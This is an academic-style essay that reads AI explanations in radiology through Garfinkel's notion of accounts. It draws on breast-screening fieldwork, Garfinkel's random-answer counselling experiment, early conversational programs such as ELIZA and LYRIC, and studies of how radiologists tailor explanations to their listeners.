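# AI explanations in radiology as accounts in Garfinkel's sense

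## What an account is and what it has to do

In ethnomethodology, a branch of sociology that Harold Garfinkel founded, an account is anything that makes a practical action understandable to other people and lets them question it. It may be a spoken reason, a note on a form, or a way of doing something that a colleague recognises at a glance. Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) in hospitals use the idea because AI tools for reading medical images often come with explanations, and the doctors who receive them must later explain their own decisions to others.

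In breast screening, for example, a radiologist looks at a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and decides whether to call the woman back for further tests (recall). Suppose a computer tool has marked a region near the edge of the image. The radiologist considers the mark and enters a decision. Later a colleague looks at the same images and asks why. Neither "The computer marked it" nor "I ignored the computer" is much of an answer. The colleague wants to hear about the breast itself, including what the region looks like, whether it shows up in the other view, and whether it was there last time. What the tool supplied helps at that point only if the radiologist can turn it into an answer of that kind.

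*Holding AI to Account* (Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield, 2022) uses this point to distinguish medicine from online shopping. A shopper can ignore an odd recommendation, but a clinician has to make sense of a candidate diagnosis because it becomes material for the clinician's own account, and the clinician's trustworthiness is at stake. The paper draws on fieldwork in breast screening and cancer clinics, much of it from the days of X-ray film and paper forms. It concedes that the technology has since changed but argues that clinicians still need to account to colleagues.

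### Observable and reportable

Ethnomethodology is the study of the methods people use to make their everyday actions recognisable and orderly to one another. For example, anyone can tell a queue from a crowd, and a sociologist who counts queues relies on that ability without examining it. An ethnomethodologist asks how the people standing there make it visible that they are queuing. Ten Have (2005) describes this as turning the knowledge that researchers share with everyone else from an unspoken resource into their object of study.

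Garfinkel introduced the word "accountable" in the opening pages of *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), using it to mean "observable and reportable". An action is accountable in this sense when other people can see what someone is doing and could say what it is. Koschmann's *Tracing the Seminal Notion of Accountability Across the Garfinkelian Œuvre* (2019) finds parts of the idea in Garfinkel's earlier writings and follows it into the late ones. Garfinkel's central recommendation was to treat running a setting and making that setting recognisable as the same activity. A radiologist who leans in to compare two views of the same breast is reading a mammogram, and by the same movements she shows everyone in the room what she is doing, without needing to add an explanation.

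So the idea of an account is much wider than giving reasons. Vom Lehn (2017) points out in *Ethnomethodology* that people rarely have to explain themselves aloud, because shocks and crises are the exception. Yet on Garfinkel's view, every action is accountable.

A better-known sociological use of the word is narrower. Scott and Lyman (1968), in *Accounts*, defined accounts as statements that people make to explain untoward behaviour and so bridge the gap between what they did and what others expected. They divided accounts into excuses, which admit that the act was bad but play down the speaker's responsibility, and justifications, which accept responsibility but deny that the act was bad. A radiologist who missed a cancer might offer the excuse that the image was blurred, or the justification that recalling every woman with such a faint shadow would frighten hundreds of healthy people. If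 the listeners honour the account, relations go back to normal. People give accounts in response to what Scott and Lyman called "valuative inquiry". Cody and Dunn, in *Accounts*, describe this as a request to explain something inappropriate or unexpected, or to explain a failure to do what others expected. Their examples are late phone calls and traffic stops.

Scott and Lyman think people give accounts only after something goes wrong. For Garfinkel, a routine "no recall" on an ordinary mammogram is already accountable, and the excuse after a missed cancer is a special case.

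"Accountable" has two senses. In the first, intelligibility, others can see what someone is doing and why. In the second, answerability, others can require a particular party to justify an action and bear the consequences. Procter and colleagues saw both in hospital meetings about cancer treatment, where accountability covered responsibility for a decision and also the everyday work of making one's action recognisable to others in the meeting. Either sense can apply without the other. A radiologist may be fully answerable for a decision that nobody, including the radiologist, can now reconstruct, and a coloured patch over a tumour may make a program's output easy to follow although no one answers for the patch. Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli, Bagci and colleagues (2026) hold in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review for practising radiologists, that radiologists remain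 professionally accountable for their clinical judgements even where hospitals and manufacturers may share the legal liability. An explanation from a tool does not by itself change that professional accountability.

### How an account works between two people

An example from the British screening programme shows most of how an account works. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and during the fieldwork they shared a paper form. *Accounts, Accountability and Agency for Safe and Ethical AI* (Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield, 2020) reproduces a form on which the first reader had written only "new" and the second had added "BT I think, HRT related".

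Without the images this is close to meaningless, because a reader cannot tell what is new or since when. But the form also had a simple outline of the breasts, on which staff marked the spot. A colleague who compares the outline with the films can tell that the word means this feature has appeared since an earlier examination. The second comment presumably attributes the feature to breast tissue that has changed under hormone replacement therapy. Ethnomethodologists call this dependence of meaning on setting indexicality, and they do not regard it as sloppiness. A fuller note would take longer to write and read, and would still depend on things its writer left unsaid.

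The word "new" also turns a pale patch among other pale patches into a possible change that the second reader has to deal with. She in turn uses the image to settle how to take the word. This two-way relation is called reflexivity, which means that an account both describes a setting and helps to make it what it is. Jayyusi (2025), in *Accounts*, makes a related point when she denies that accounts are "docile narratives". They are actions with consequences, and people can demand explanations of them. The second reader could ask what her colleague meant by "new", or why he wrote so little.

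He wrote so little because of who would read it. Harvey Sacks, who started the study of recorded conversation within ethnomethodology, used the term "recipient design" for how speakers fit what they say to what a particular listener knows and needs. One word may be enough for another screening radiologist. A surgeon would want the size and position of the feature, and the woman would want to know what happens next and how worried to be. These are different accounts of the same decision, and none is the real account that the others simplify.

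When recipient design fails, people turn to repair, which means noticing that something was not understood or does not make sense, and putting it right. For example, the radiologist sees the surgeon frown and rephrases the explanation. Repair is so common in talk that people easily overlook how much it requires. The speaker has to notice the trouble, work out what kind it is, and know the subject and the listener well enough to say something better.

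### Formal, situated and natural accounts

Procter and colleagues sort accounts into three types.

A formal account is a record, such as minutes, a written protocol or a completed screening report, that serves in different situations. People who were not present can consult it years later, but it is inflexible because its writer cannot adapt it to readers nobody foresaw.

A situated account is an explanation for a particular person at a particular moment. Someone reading an image may give one when a colleague asks "why did you bring her back?", or may head off expected puzzlement, perhaps with a line about an old surgical scar. A senior radiologist may also give one while working, by talking a trainee through an image. Situated accounts are easier to understand than formal ones and are open to repair. Procter and colleagues list requirements for giving them that seem hard to build into software: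 somebody has to recognise that an account is needed, grasp the local circumstances, and have the competence to respond to them.

A natural account is an action so familiar that nobody needs it explained. In the screening fieldwork, radiologists held a magnifying glass to the film or measured a feature with their fingers, and no colleague asked why. This familiarity belongs to a group, and a visitor might well have asked. Members of the group also expect things to be done in a certain order and certain words to go together, so a radiologist who mentions a "lesion" surprises nobody by going on to its "margin". This familiarity rests on a kind of trust, in which each person assumes that the others are engaged in the same practice and are competent at it. Procter and colleagues treat natural accountability as the ideal. They think it unlikely that any AI system could take a colleague's place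 in it, but they think close observation could capture some of what experts take for granted.

The types describe how an account is used more than what kind of object it is. A finished screening form is a formal account, since others may consult it later. It was also a situated account, in that the first reader wrote it for the second, who shares the same training.

### Bad records and good reasons

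Garfinkel had found the same doubleness at a psychiatric clinic in California in the 1950s. He and Egon Bittner examined the clinic's patient files, and most lacked information that looked important. Bittner had first-hand experience of such places, having worked as a research social scientist at a neuropsychiatric institute during his graduate studies, according to *Egon Bittner* (Carlin and Slack, 2013). Garfinkel's chapter on the study, "Good organizational reasons for 'bad' clinical records", attributes the gaps to organizational reasons rather than to careless staff.

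Garfinkel's explanation, which Procter and colleagues retell, depends on the purpose of the files. They were clearly inadequate as actuarial records, from which an outsider could work out what had happened to each patient, but they were adequate as records of a "therapeutic contract" between the clinic and the patient, provided that the reader knew what clinic staff knew. For Garfinkel, this meant knowing the people the record was about and the people who had written in it, how the clinic was organised and run at the time of reading, what history the staff and patients had with one another, and how to read a record in that clinic. Each member of staff also expected the others to know these things and to expect the same in return. The gaps arose because staff filled in files in ways they took for granted as right.

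Procter and colleagues draw from this a notion of organisational accountability, in which a record or an action has to be adequate for anyone who understands how the organisation works. That audience is much larger than one friend but still far short of everyone.

People could use this argument to excuse almost any poor file. It rests on a study of one clinic and does not show that the clinic treated its patients well. A record that satisfies the staff may also be inadequate for a patient who moves to another town. The argument does show that nobody can judge whether an account is complete without considering who will read it and for what purpose. Those purposes are harder to separate for screening forms than they were in Garfinkel's clinic, because others may reopen a form whenever a question arises about the decision. A one-word note to a colleague then has to be defensible to hospital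 managers, professional bodies, lawyers, or the woman and her family, who may question how the radiologist filled in the form as well as the decision.

Bittner (1965), in *The Concept of Organization*, extended the point from records to rules. He observed that people use rules to interpret actions afterwards as well as to guide them in advance. We can tell what a driver signalling in the middle of an intersection is doing because we know the rule for left turns. Members of an organisation can therefore respect a rule while finding in it the means to do what needs doing, a skill Bittner called the gambit of compliance. If a protocol requires readers to recall women with "suspicious" features, a radiologist uneasy about a faint distortion can describe it as suspicious, and so follow the protocol while using it to justify a recall. This need not be dishonest. Her colleagues will accept the description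 if a competent reader could give it.

Bittner added that when members' own small part of the work looks senseless, they can appeal to the organisation as a whole, which he called corroborative reference. A reader who passes one normal mammogram after another sees little result from any single decision, but can explain the work by the purpose of the screening programme. Bittner offered these ideas as preliminary examples and left them for later research to test. He also insisted that people need the right to use an organisation's rules, as well as knowing how to use them correctly. Members grant that right to people whose competence they recognise, so they may not accept a newcomer's reason even when it is correct.

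### Five conditions for a good account

The five conditions below combine ideas from Garfinkel, Sacks, Bittner, and Procter and colleagues. None of them gives such a list, and most of their work describes what people do without setting requirements. This leaves open whether descriptions of human conduct can justify requirements for machines.

1. A competent colleague can understand it. Garfinkel's clinic sets the standard here, and it is the standard of an insider. A note that baffles a patient can pass, while a complete description of a neural network's arithmetic that baffles a radiologist fails.
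2. It fits the case and the recipient. This is Sacks's recipient design, together with the tie to circumstances that marks a situated account. "Dense tissue can hide tumours" is true, and useless to a colleague who asks about this patch in this breast.
3. It is open to repair. The recipient can say that it makes no sense and get something better back. Repeating the same words does not count.
4. Its giver backs it. There is somebody whom others can require to justify the account, and who has something to lose by having given it carelessly. The giver may be wrong; backing is not proof. Here answerability enters the list, and here the synthesis goes furthest beyond its sources, which speak more often of trust, competence and the right to speak.
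5. The recipient can reuse it in an account of her own. Procter and colleagues supply this one. The radiologist who accepts a colleague's reading, or a tool's, will have to defend the result to a third person in terms that person accepts.

An account can meet some of the conditions without meeting the others. A respected senior radiologist who says only "I don't like the look of that" backs the remark with a reputation and will probably say more if pressed, but the junior who hears it can do little with it in front of a surgeon. A textbook, by contrast, is clear and easy to cite but contains nothing about the patient at hand.

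An account can also meet all five and be mistaken. Two radiologists may use all the right terms and agree that a cancer is a harmless cyst. Good accounts make such a mistake easier to find and trace because they contain claims about the breast that a third person can check against the image, but showing that a decision is accurate requires separate evidence.

### The main kinds of machine explanation

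Computer scientists classify explanations by scope. A global explanation covers how a model behaves in general, and a local explanation covers a single output. Explanations also differ in form, and Durak and colleagues describe most of the forms a radiologist is likely to see.

| Form | What reaches the radiologist | Usual scope |
|---|---|---|
| Performance figures | How often the model is right, ideally by type of lesion and region of the breast | Global |
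| Concept test | How often a feature with a clinical name, such as a spiky margin, raises the model's score | Global |
| Image overlay, or saliency map | A coloured layer over the regions that most influenced the output | Local |
| Similar cases | Earlier images that resemble this one, with their diagnoses | Local |
| Counterfactual | A version of the image that would have led to a different output | Local |
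| Written reasons | A justification in ordinary language next to the answer | Local |

Procter and colleagues see a parallel between global explanations and formal accounts, and another between local explanations and situated accounts. The first holds up well, because a table of error rates, like a set of minutes, is the same for every reader. The second needs more care. A saliency map belongs to one image, so it is local and meets part of the second condition, but it is not situated, because a trainee, a surgeon and an experienced screening radiologist would all see the same colours. Procter and colleagues suggest that a tool might provide several kinds of account for users to choose from and combine, which would leave users to do the recipient design.

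Researchers have rarely checked how good these explanations are. Durak and colleagues cite a systematic review of 490 radiology studies that used deep learning and were published between January 2016 and January 2021. The researchers included some form of explanation in 179 of these studies and formally measured its quality in only one.

Part of the difficulty is that quality has two meanings here. Durak and colleagues distinguish plausibility, which is how well an explanation matches what a clinician would expect, from faithfulness, which is how well it reflects the computation that produced the output. An overlay can mark the tumour exactly and still misrepresent what drove the model's score. Plausibility is close to the first of the five conditions. None of the five corresponds to faithfulness, because colleagues do not ask one another how their brains produced a judgement. When the second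 reader writes "HRT related", she makes a claim about the breast, and her colleague can check it against the films and hold her responsible for it. A program cannot be held responsible in that way, so the faithfulness of its explanation has to provide some of the assurance that a colleague's word would.

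## Garfinkel's random counsellor and his work on computers

In the late 1950s Garfinkel gave ten undergraduates advice that had no reasoning behind it, but they found plenty of reasoning in it. People usually assume that whoever gives a sensible answer had reasons for it, and the experiment shows that this assumption can be wrong. Garfinkel describes the experiment in chapter 3 of *Studies in Ethnomethodology*. An earlier version, which he handed out at a sociology congress in 1959, was published in 2019 as *Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures*.

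### The counselling experiment

The students believed that the psychiatry department was looking for new ways to advise people on personal problems. Each met an experimenter who posed as a trainee counsellor. The student described a serious problem and then asked yes-or-no questions, which the counsellor answered over an intercom from the next room. After each answer, the student pulled out a wall plug so that the counsellor could not hear, and recorded a comment on tape. The experimenter told the students that most people wanted to ask at least ten questions.

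Garfinkel used a table of random numbers to decide the order of the answers beforehand. The counsellor left a standard pause before each answer, but nothing the student said could change what the answer would be. Students who asked the same number of questions got the same series of answers.

Garfinkel printed two of the transcripts in full. One student, who was Jewish, had been dating a gentile girl for two months, and his father made digs about it without forbidding it. The other was doing badly in physics and wondered whether to switch to mathematics. Both received the same first nine answers: no, yes, yes, yes, no, no, yes, no, no. The first student heard advice to talk to his father, say nothing to the girl about the trouble at home, not ask her to convert, and bring up any children in a neutral religion. The second heard that he should stay in physics and study in the library, and then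 that he would not get his degree. From two more answers, he understood that he should leave college and would get an Air Force commission, which normally requires a degree. He concluded that he should quit and get the commission, "but how I don't know".

None of the ten students had trouble getting through the questions or summing up the advice. The first student thought most of the answers were ones he would have given himself. He attributed the surprising ones to the counsellor not knowing his father, but also believed that the counsellor was "completely aware of the situation at hand".

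### The documentary method of interpretation

Garfinkel explained this with the documentary method of interpretation, an idea he took from the sociologist Karl Mannheim. A person using the method treats something she sees or hears as "the document of", or a sign of, an underlying pattern. She works out the pattern from the signs, but she also interprets each sign by what she already takes the pattern to be, so the signs and the pattern support each other.

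The first student's ninth question is a good example of this. By then he was imagining himself married to the girl, with children growing up in the neutral religion. He asked whether they should tell the children about the old religious difference or let them believe that their parents had always held the new religion. The counsellor answered no.

The student took the counsellor's "no" as an answer to his question, although "no" does not choose between two alternatives. He had to find a question that it did answer, so he heard it as a no to keeping the secret, and did not remark on having made a choice. He then supplied a reason from what anybody knows about families: the children would find out and feel that their parents had been sneaking. He credited the counsellor with the idea, saying he "kinda" agreed, as though the counsellor had proposed telling the children.

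The reading also fitted the student's interpretation of the previous answer, another "no", which he had taken as advice against moving away from both families because that would be running from the problem. Together the two answers suggested a counsellor who favoured facing difficulties openly. The fifth answer, against telling the girl about the trouble at home, does not fit that pattern, but the student did not go back to it. If he had preferred secrecy, he could have heard the same "no" as advice against telling the children.

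Garfinkel found such moves throughout the transcripts. When the physics student asked whether he should come to school every night after supper to study, the counsellor answered no. The student reported, "He says I shouldn't come to school and study," crediting the counsellor with a thought he had supplied himself. Students who could not understand an answer waited for a later one to clear it up. If two answers conflicted, they decided that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime, had changed his mind, or did not know the problem well enough, or that they had phrased the question badly.

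The students accepted an interpretation only if it made the advice fit what they thought a sensible person would know and value about families, colleges and careers. Some suspected a trick but found the suspicion hard to keep up. It faded when the answers made "good sense", and was least likely to last when they agreed with what the student already thought. Students who suspected a trick were still using the documentary method, because they read each answer as a sign of the deceit.

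Garfinkel thought professional sociologists worked in much the same way as the students, for instance when they accepted a description as fact because it agreed with what they already counted as fact. Working this way need not be a sign of gullibility. People have to act before they know everything, and a person who refused to read anything into a bare "no" would find ordinary conversation impossible.

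### What a sensible answer is evidence of

Garfinkel's students made sense of advice that had no connection with their questions, so people who receive an answer can supply its sense themselves. The fact that people find an explanation sensible therefore does not show that there were reasons behind it. It would be good evidence of reasons only if people found unreasoned answers sensible much less often than reasoned ones.

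The experiment does not show that sensible explanations are usually empty, because a real counsellor's answers would presumably have made sense too. Garfinkel had no comparison group with a real counsellor, and he designed the set-up to exaggerate the method so that he could examine it. One-word answers also leave the listener to supply nearly all the meaning. A paragraph about a particular breast contains claims that may conflict with the image, so the reader has more chances to notice that something is wrong. A bare computer mark on a mammogram is closer to the counsellor's "no", because readers also have to make sense of it without a stated reason.

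The counsellor meets a surprising three of the five conditions for a good account. The students understood his answers, fitted them to their own cases, and could have repeated the advice to a parent with reasons attached. They did nearly all of this themselves, but a questionnaire on whether the advice was clear, relevant and useful might not have revealed that. He fails the other two conditions, repair and backing. Students could ask another question, but the counsellor could not notice their trouble or rephrase anything. The physics student twice asked whether the counsellor was still there, and those were the only times the reply depended on the question. As for backing, the students wrongly assumed that someone had thought about their problem and meant what he said.

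### ELIZA and LYRIC

Garfinkel had been running experiments with random yes-or-no answers since 1946. In *Machine Down*, Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues (2023) use his archive to reconstruct how he extended this interest to computers between 1967 and 1969.

The first program was ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1964 and 1966. A user typed a sentence, and the program searched it for keywords and applied rules from a separate script. In a passage that Smithsonian Magazine quotes, Weizenbaum explained that it could turn "I am blah" into "How long have you been blah" whatever "blah" meant. If it found no keyword, it could print something like "Please go on". The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a therapist of Carl Rogers's school, who mostly turns the patient's words into questions. The role suited the program because such a therapist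 can seem to know almost nothing about the world without puzzling the patient.

Weizenbaum's secretary, while trying ELIZA, asked him to leave the room so that she could continue in private. He was alarmed that a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Garfinkel thought the users were doing something ordinary and skilled. In a 1966 grant proposal to the US Air Force, he pointed out that studying conversations with a program has an advantage, because the analyst can read the rules that produce the program's side and then look for how the user turns that output into a reasonable conversation. At a recorded meeting at Harvard in March 1968, Garfinkel said that ELIZA supplied only one half of the exchange, and that nobody could understand what it was doing without "the other violinist".

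Eisenmann and colleagues connect this with what Garfinkel called trust conditions. People in a conversation assume that the others are following the same rules, and treat them as competent until they show otherwise. ELIZA's users treated the program the same way, and then had to do extra work to keep the conversation going. *Machine Down* attributes their satisfaction to this work, and reports a similar effect in the yes-or-no experiments. This is plausible, but Garfinkel's 1959 list of findings includes no measure of satisfaction that could test it.

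The second program, LYRIC, was teaching software for physics and mathematics. At the University of California, Los Angeles, in early 1969, Garfinkel and his student William Korn tried to make conversations with it go wrong, because trouble reveals expectations that nobody notices while things run smoothly. In one run Garfinkel typed little except hesitations, such as "Uh" and "Well", and a remark that he was thinking about what to tell. A human listener would have waited, but this run ended with the message "MACHINE DOWN", apparently because the program had crashed. Korn answered LYRIC's questions with the words of a Beatles song until it printed an apology and a message that it had to return control to its supervisor. The two men also wrote their own scripts. One replied "Your what?" to sentences containing "my", and two others randomised the replies, as in the counsellor experiment.

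The archive holds fifteen LYRIC runs. They probably stopped because Garfinkel did not get his grant, and he left almost all of this work unpublished. Since the people at the keyboard were trying to break the program, the runs are poor evidence of how ordinary users would have treated it. On one printout, Garfinkel contrasted the finished, "docile" text with the same text as someone meets it for the first time, line by line. His note applies to anyone who evaluates explanations from transcripts. A user can easily look foolish to a reader who already knows how the conversation ends, but the user had to decide what to make of each line before the next one came.

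Garfinkel did not try to settle whether ELIZA understood anybody. He had taken the same attitude to witches at a meeting in 1964, where the sociologist Erving Goffman argued that sociologists should correct people who believe in witches. Garfinkel and Sacks replied that sociologists should show how people make witches real and consequential for one another. But this attitude makes it awkward for anyone who holds it to judge whether a machine's explanation is good enough.

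### From describing people to designing machines

Graham Button, an ethnomethodologist, and Paul Dourish, a computer scientist, ran into this problem while working together at Xerox. Their paper *Technomethodology* (1996) describes a print shop whose operators had informal ways of evening out busy and slack periods. A new computer system enforced the official workflow and prevented these adjustments. Orders ran late and overtime rose. An ethnomethodologist can explain such a failure well, but the explanation does not tell a designer what to build, because the next system will change the practices the ethnomethodologist has described. Button and Dourish call this the paradox of technomethodology.

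Dourish and Button (1998), in *On "Technomethodology"*, borrow a principle from ethnomethodology instead of copying any particular human practice. People act in ways that let others see what they are doing, so a computer system should continuously offer an account of its own behaviour. Their example is copying files. A user drags some files to a folder that is actually on a distant machine, and a progress bar fills to 40 per cent and stops. The user cannot tell whether the computer has read 40 per cent of the files from the local disk, written 40 per cent to the distant one, or brought all of them 40 per cent of the way.

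Dourish and Button propose to show copying as a flow of data through containers, such as a disk cache and a network connection, with rules for passing data from each to the next. The user could then see which part of the flow the progress bar was measuring and where the data had stopped. Such an account leaves out most of the electronics. The system has to produce it during each copy, since designers cannot foresee every circumstance in which someone will need it. It should also be available in normal use, not only after a failure, so that a user can judge whether the copy will finish before her lift home arrives.

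The account is trustworthy because it has a "causal connection" to the system, so when the system's behaviour changes, the account changes with it. The answers Garfinkel's counsellor gave had no such connection to any reasoning about the problem. Button and Dourish call this connection the account's backing, but it is not backing in the sense of the fourth condition, which requires somebody who has something to lose. They say explicitly that "accountable", in their usage, has nothing to do with holding anyone responsible. Their design therefore aims to make the system intelligible, not to make anyone answerable for it. The design also suits file copying better than image reading, because engineers wrote the steps of a copy and can name them, whereas a trained neural network does not come with a list of steps that a radiologist would recognise.

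Button and Dourish also warn against turning descriptions directly into rules. Ethnomethodologists use general concepts to describe what people do, while programmers use theirs to make a machine do something. Some designers had taken the published model of how speakers take turns and built its rules into computer dialogues. Button and Dourish thought this missed the point of the model, which was how speakers keep a conversation going together.

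Reeves (2022), in *Navigating Incommensurability Between Ethnomethodology, Conversation Analysis, and Artificial Intelligence*, is more doubtful about the whole partnership. Fields are incommensurable when they lack a common measure, so that even the words they share have different meanings. Reeves takes up a 1995 argument by Button and others that attributing intelligence to a computer is a category mistake, that is, applying a concept to the wrong kind of thing. "Natural language understanding", for example, is the name of a technical field and does not refer to understanding in the everyday sense. Because the objection is about what a word means, the enormous improvement in language models since Reeves wrote does not answer it. In radiology, the objection would be that a saliency map cannot explain anything, although a person can use one to explain something.

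Reeves considers how ethnomethodologists might respond to AI. They could try to convert AI researchers, supply them with field studies, learn to build the systems themselves, or criticise concepts such as "explainable AI". He fears that if they supply studies, technologists will set the questions and then move on to the next fashion, and he does not claim to have the answer. *The (Ir)relevance of Ethnomethodology and Conversation Analysis for Technology Companies* (Rudaz, 2025) continues the argument by discussing incommensurability within the firms that make the technology.

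The objection is correct that a description of people alone implies no requirement for machines. A requirement also needs a purpose, and in a hospital the purpose comes from radiologists' work, because they must defend their decisions to colleagues. The five conditions are defensible as requirements for that purpose. They would need revising if the reasons radiologists accept from one another changed, which new technology may well cause.

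Developers usually treat an explanation as something a system produces, which they can score on its own. Albert, Buschmeier and colleagues (2023), in *What "counts" as explanation in social interaction?*, argue that explaining is a social action to which both parties must keep contributing, and that technical explanations that ignore this are one-size-fits-all. According to Horizon's *What counts as explanation in social interaction?*, a notice from a research institute where Reeves is an investigator, the aim was to extend and question the technical idea of explanation by examining recorded encounters with AI. They did not set out to replace the existing scores with a better one. Mathur and Desai (2026) similarly argue that researchers study explanations as fixed objects, although users of conversational systems experience them as dialogue, in which timing, tone and earlier exchanges matter.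 They support this with illustrative scenarios and present it as a provocation.

This view explains why repair is so hard to provide in a printed explanation. Taking turns is not enough to make an explanation a joint achievement, since Garfinkel's counsellor answered all twelve of the physics student's questions, but at random. For both parties to contribute, the explainer's next turn must depend on what the recipient has just failed to understand. An evaluator can test for this by telling a system in several different ways that its explanation makes no sense, and checking whether its replies differ accordingly.

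## How radiologists account to one another

In the British breast screening programme, a woman's X-rays and a form pass between several members of staff, who may never discuss her case aloud. Each adds a little to the form and has to make sense of what the others wrote. The detailed research on how they do this is more than two decades old. For *Human Factors in Computer-aided Mammography*, Hartswood (1999) spent two months in one screening centre and a week in each of five others, and watched twenty reading sessions. Procter and colleagues rely on a later study from the same group. Both studies describe work with film and paper.

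### One mammogram, two readers

The radiographer, who takes the X-rays but does not usually interpret them, writes on the form first. In Procter and colleagues' examples, she might note a cyst, some moles, or a pain in the left breast and arm that the family doctor thinks is muscular. She also records how she set up the machine. In Hartswood's centres, radiographers marked scars and blemishes because these can look like a lesion on film. They also noted when a woman's build made a perfect image impossible, so the reader did not ask for a pointless repeat. The woman has gone home by the time anyone reads the films, so the reader cannot ask her questions and has to rely on the notes.

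The first reader then compares views. An X-ray flattens the breast, so pieces of normal tissue at different depths can overlap and look like a lump, which readers call a composite shadow. A second X-ray from another angle often separates them, so radiographers take one view diagonally (the oblique) and sometimes another from above (the craniocaudal, or CC). One reader showed Hartswood a dense patch on the oblique view that was "spread out" on the CC view, and passed it as harmless.

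Readers also compare current films with those from earlier visits, which lets them call a feature "new", but justifying that word can take a good deal of work. One reader found what might have been a lymph node that did not appear on the older films, but he suspected that those films had covered less of the breast. He fetched another set from the record bag and could not find the possible node there either. He then put old and current films back to back on the viewer to see whether they showed the same area, decided that the feature had appeared since the last visit, and recalled the woman.

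If a feature still looks suspicious, readers "undress" it by breaking it down into properties they can name. For specks of calcium, the important properties are size, shape, margin, number and distribution. Harmless specks are usually larger and coarser, with smooth edges, and are often scattered through both breasts. Worrying specks are tiny, irregular and clustered, although a calcified artery or talcum powder can look like them. With a spiky mass, readers try to trace the lines through it. Lines that continue out the other side suggest overlapping tissue, while lines that seem drawn in towards the centre suggest a tumour.

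Charles Goodwin calls a trained group's shared way of seeing and describing its material "professional vision". Undressing is a good example because it joins looking to describing. The properties that persuade the reader are the same ones a colleague would look for, so by the time she has decided, she also has most of an account. If she says "the lines go straight through it", a colleague can check that on the film in a few seconds.

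### Why a few words are enough

On the form described earlier, the first reader wrote "new" and the second wrote "BT I think, HRT related". Hartswood found many notes of this sort. "BT" stands for breast tissue, "NRC" for no real change since the previous films, and "Comp CC Ok" for a composite shadow that is absent from the CC view. Some readers wrote only "Benign". The notes vary in how much reasoning they contain. "Benign" is only a verdict, "BT" identifies the feature, and "Comp CC Ok" includes the evidence and where a colleague can find it.

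In five words, the second reader identifies the patch as normal tissue, admits some doubt, and names a cause. The second reader also answers the first. A new patch in a woman over fifty needs explaining, and hormone replacement therapy (HRT) explains how it could be both new and harmless. HRT can partly reverse the changes of the menopause, so that glandular tissue grows back in patches.

Anyone relying on the comment needs the films and the marked outline, and must know the abbreviations and how HRT affects a mammogram. They also need to know whether the clinic asks women about HRT. Only two of Hartswood's six centres did, and readers in the others still attributed patches to it. The same comment might therefore be based on a fact from the woman's history or a guess from her X-ray, and the form alone might not show which.

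Hormone replacement therapy (HRT) is a tempting explanation because it could account for so many changes. A reader in a centre that did not ask women about HRT told Hartswood that she had to be careful "not to over rationalise". She would usually accept it as the reason for several extra patches, but would probably recall a woman who had only one. Garfinkel's students could also fit almost any answer into a pattern they had already chosen, but this reader limited what she would attribute to HRT, and a colleague would look at the same films.

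Staff in only two of the six centres routinely wrote notes about harmless features. One reader explained that a colleague can learn from such notes "whether you've seen it and what your opinion is". The note shows that its writer was paying attention, and the second reader can judge her own reading against it. Hartswood, Procter and colleagues (2002), in *Performance management in breast screening*, describe how practices that developed among readers help to keep their performance within acceptable levels. A reader in one centre routinely checked his decisions against the first reader's, and when he found that he had missed an obvious spiky lesion, he went back and read the whole set again.

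Radiologists leave out of their reports what they expect any colleague to see. One noticed some new lymph nodes but said they were common and "not worth commenting on". A competent second radiologist would understand the omission, although on the page it looks the same as an oversight.

### The cancer meeting

Clinicians, radiologists, pathologists, nurses and administrative staff meet as a multidisciplinary team to decide the next step in a patient's breast cancer treatment. Procter and colleagues observed such meetings to help improve the Nottingham Prognostic Index, a score that predicts a patient's outcome from factors such as tumour size and grade.

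The meetings took place at the start of the day, before the patients arrived, and followed a printed list of appointments. For each patient, the responsible clinician gave a short history. A radiologist then described the images as they appeared on a screen at the front. The pathologist summarised what the laboratory had found in the biopsy or the tissue surgeons had removed, and handed the printed report to the clinician, who took notes from it and filed it in the patient's record. The clinician then proposed a next step, or worked one out with the others, and wrote the decision on the meeting's record form. Nurses and administrative staff copied it onto their own forms.

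This order gives everybody a time to speak, and anyone who breaks in at another time needs a reason. Nurses add or correct details of the patient's life, and administrators point out errors in the record. An unexpected result can interrupt the routine while clinicians ask anyone in the room with relevant knowledge to say more. For example, if the radiologist has described a small tumour and the pathologist reports a much larger one, the clinician can ask how each of them measured it. The radiologist can point to the edges she used on the image and, if the clinician still looks puzzled, try again with the other view. By contrast, the second reader of a screening form can write a disagreement underneath, but the first reader may not be there to answer it.

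Most of the people who prepared the evidence are at the meeting, so they can vouch for it themselves. Procter and colleagues add that staff learn from hearing one another. A nurse learns what a competent reading of a mammogram sounds like and may notice a strange one, though she does not learn to read mammograms as well as a radiologist. That seems likely, but they describe the meetings in general terms and do not reproduce any arguments from them. They show that the meeting gives people an opportunity to question a result, but not how often a nurse uses it to question a consultant.

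The record form has spaces for the radiology, the pathology and the decision, and the clinician fills it in as people talk. It ties the decision to a clinician whom others can ask about it later. It also leaves out much of the conversation, so someone who opens the file a year later will find the measurements and the treatment plan, but perhaps little of the argument that connected them.

### Explaining to experts and to novices

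How much a radiologist says depends on who is listening. Kaufman and Kirsh (2022), in *Cognitive Differences in Human and AI Explanation*, measured this with seven attending radiologists (fully qualified specialists) and six residents (doctors training in radiology) in the United States. Each participant explained about twelve chest X-rays of possible COVID-19 patients aloud over a video link, as if a colleague had asked for a second opinion. Before each image, the researchers said whether this colleague was an attending radiologist, a resident or a medical student. They showed half of the images again with a different kind of listener.

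| Average per explanation | For an attending radiologist | For a resident | For a student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 110 | 151 | 280 |
| Diagnostic terms | 3.2 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Extra help in recognising a finding | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| General advice on interpreting X-rays | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Hedging (weighted score) | 8.0 | 10.4 | 12.7 |

The student got about two and a half times as many words as the specialist, and much of the difference was teaching. The student heard almost nine times as much general advice on interpreting X-rays, but only a third more diagnostic terms. An expert would find most of that advice a waste of time, so no single explanation would have suited both listeners. The differences between explanations for residents and for specialists were smaller, and most were not statistically significant.

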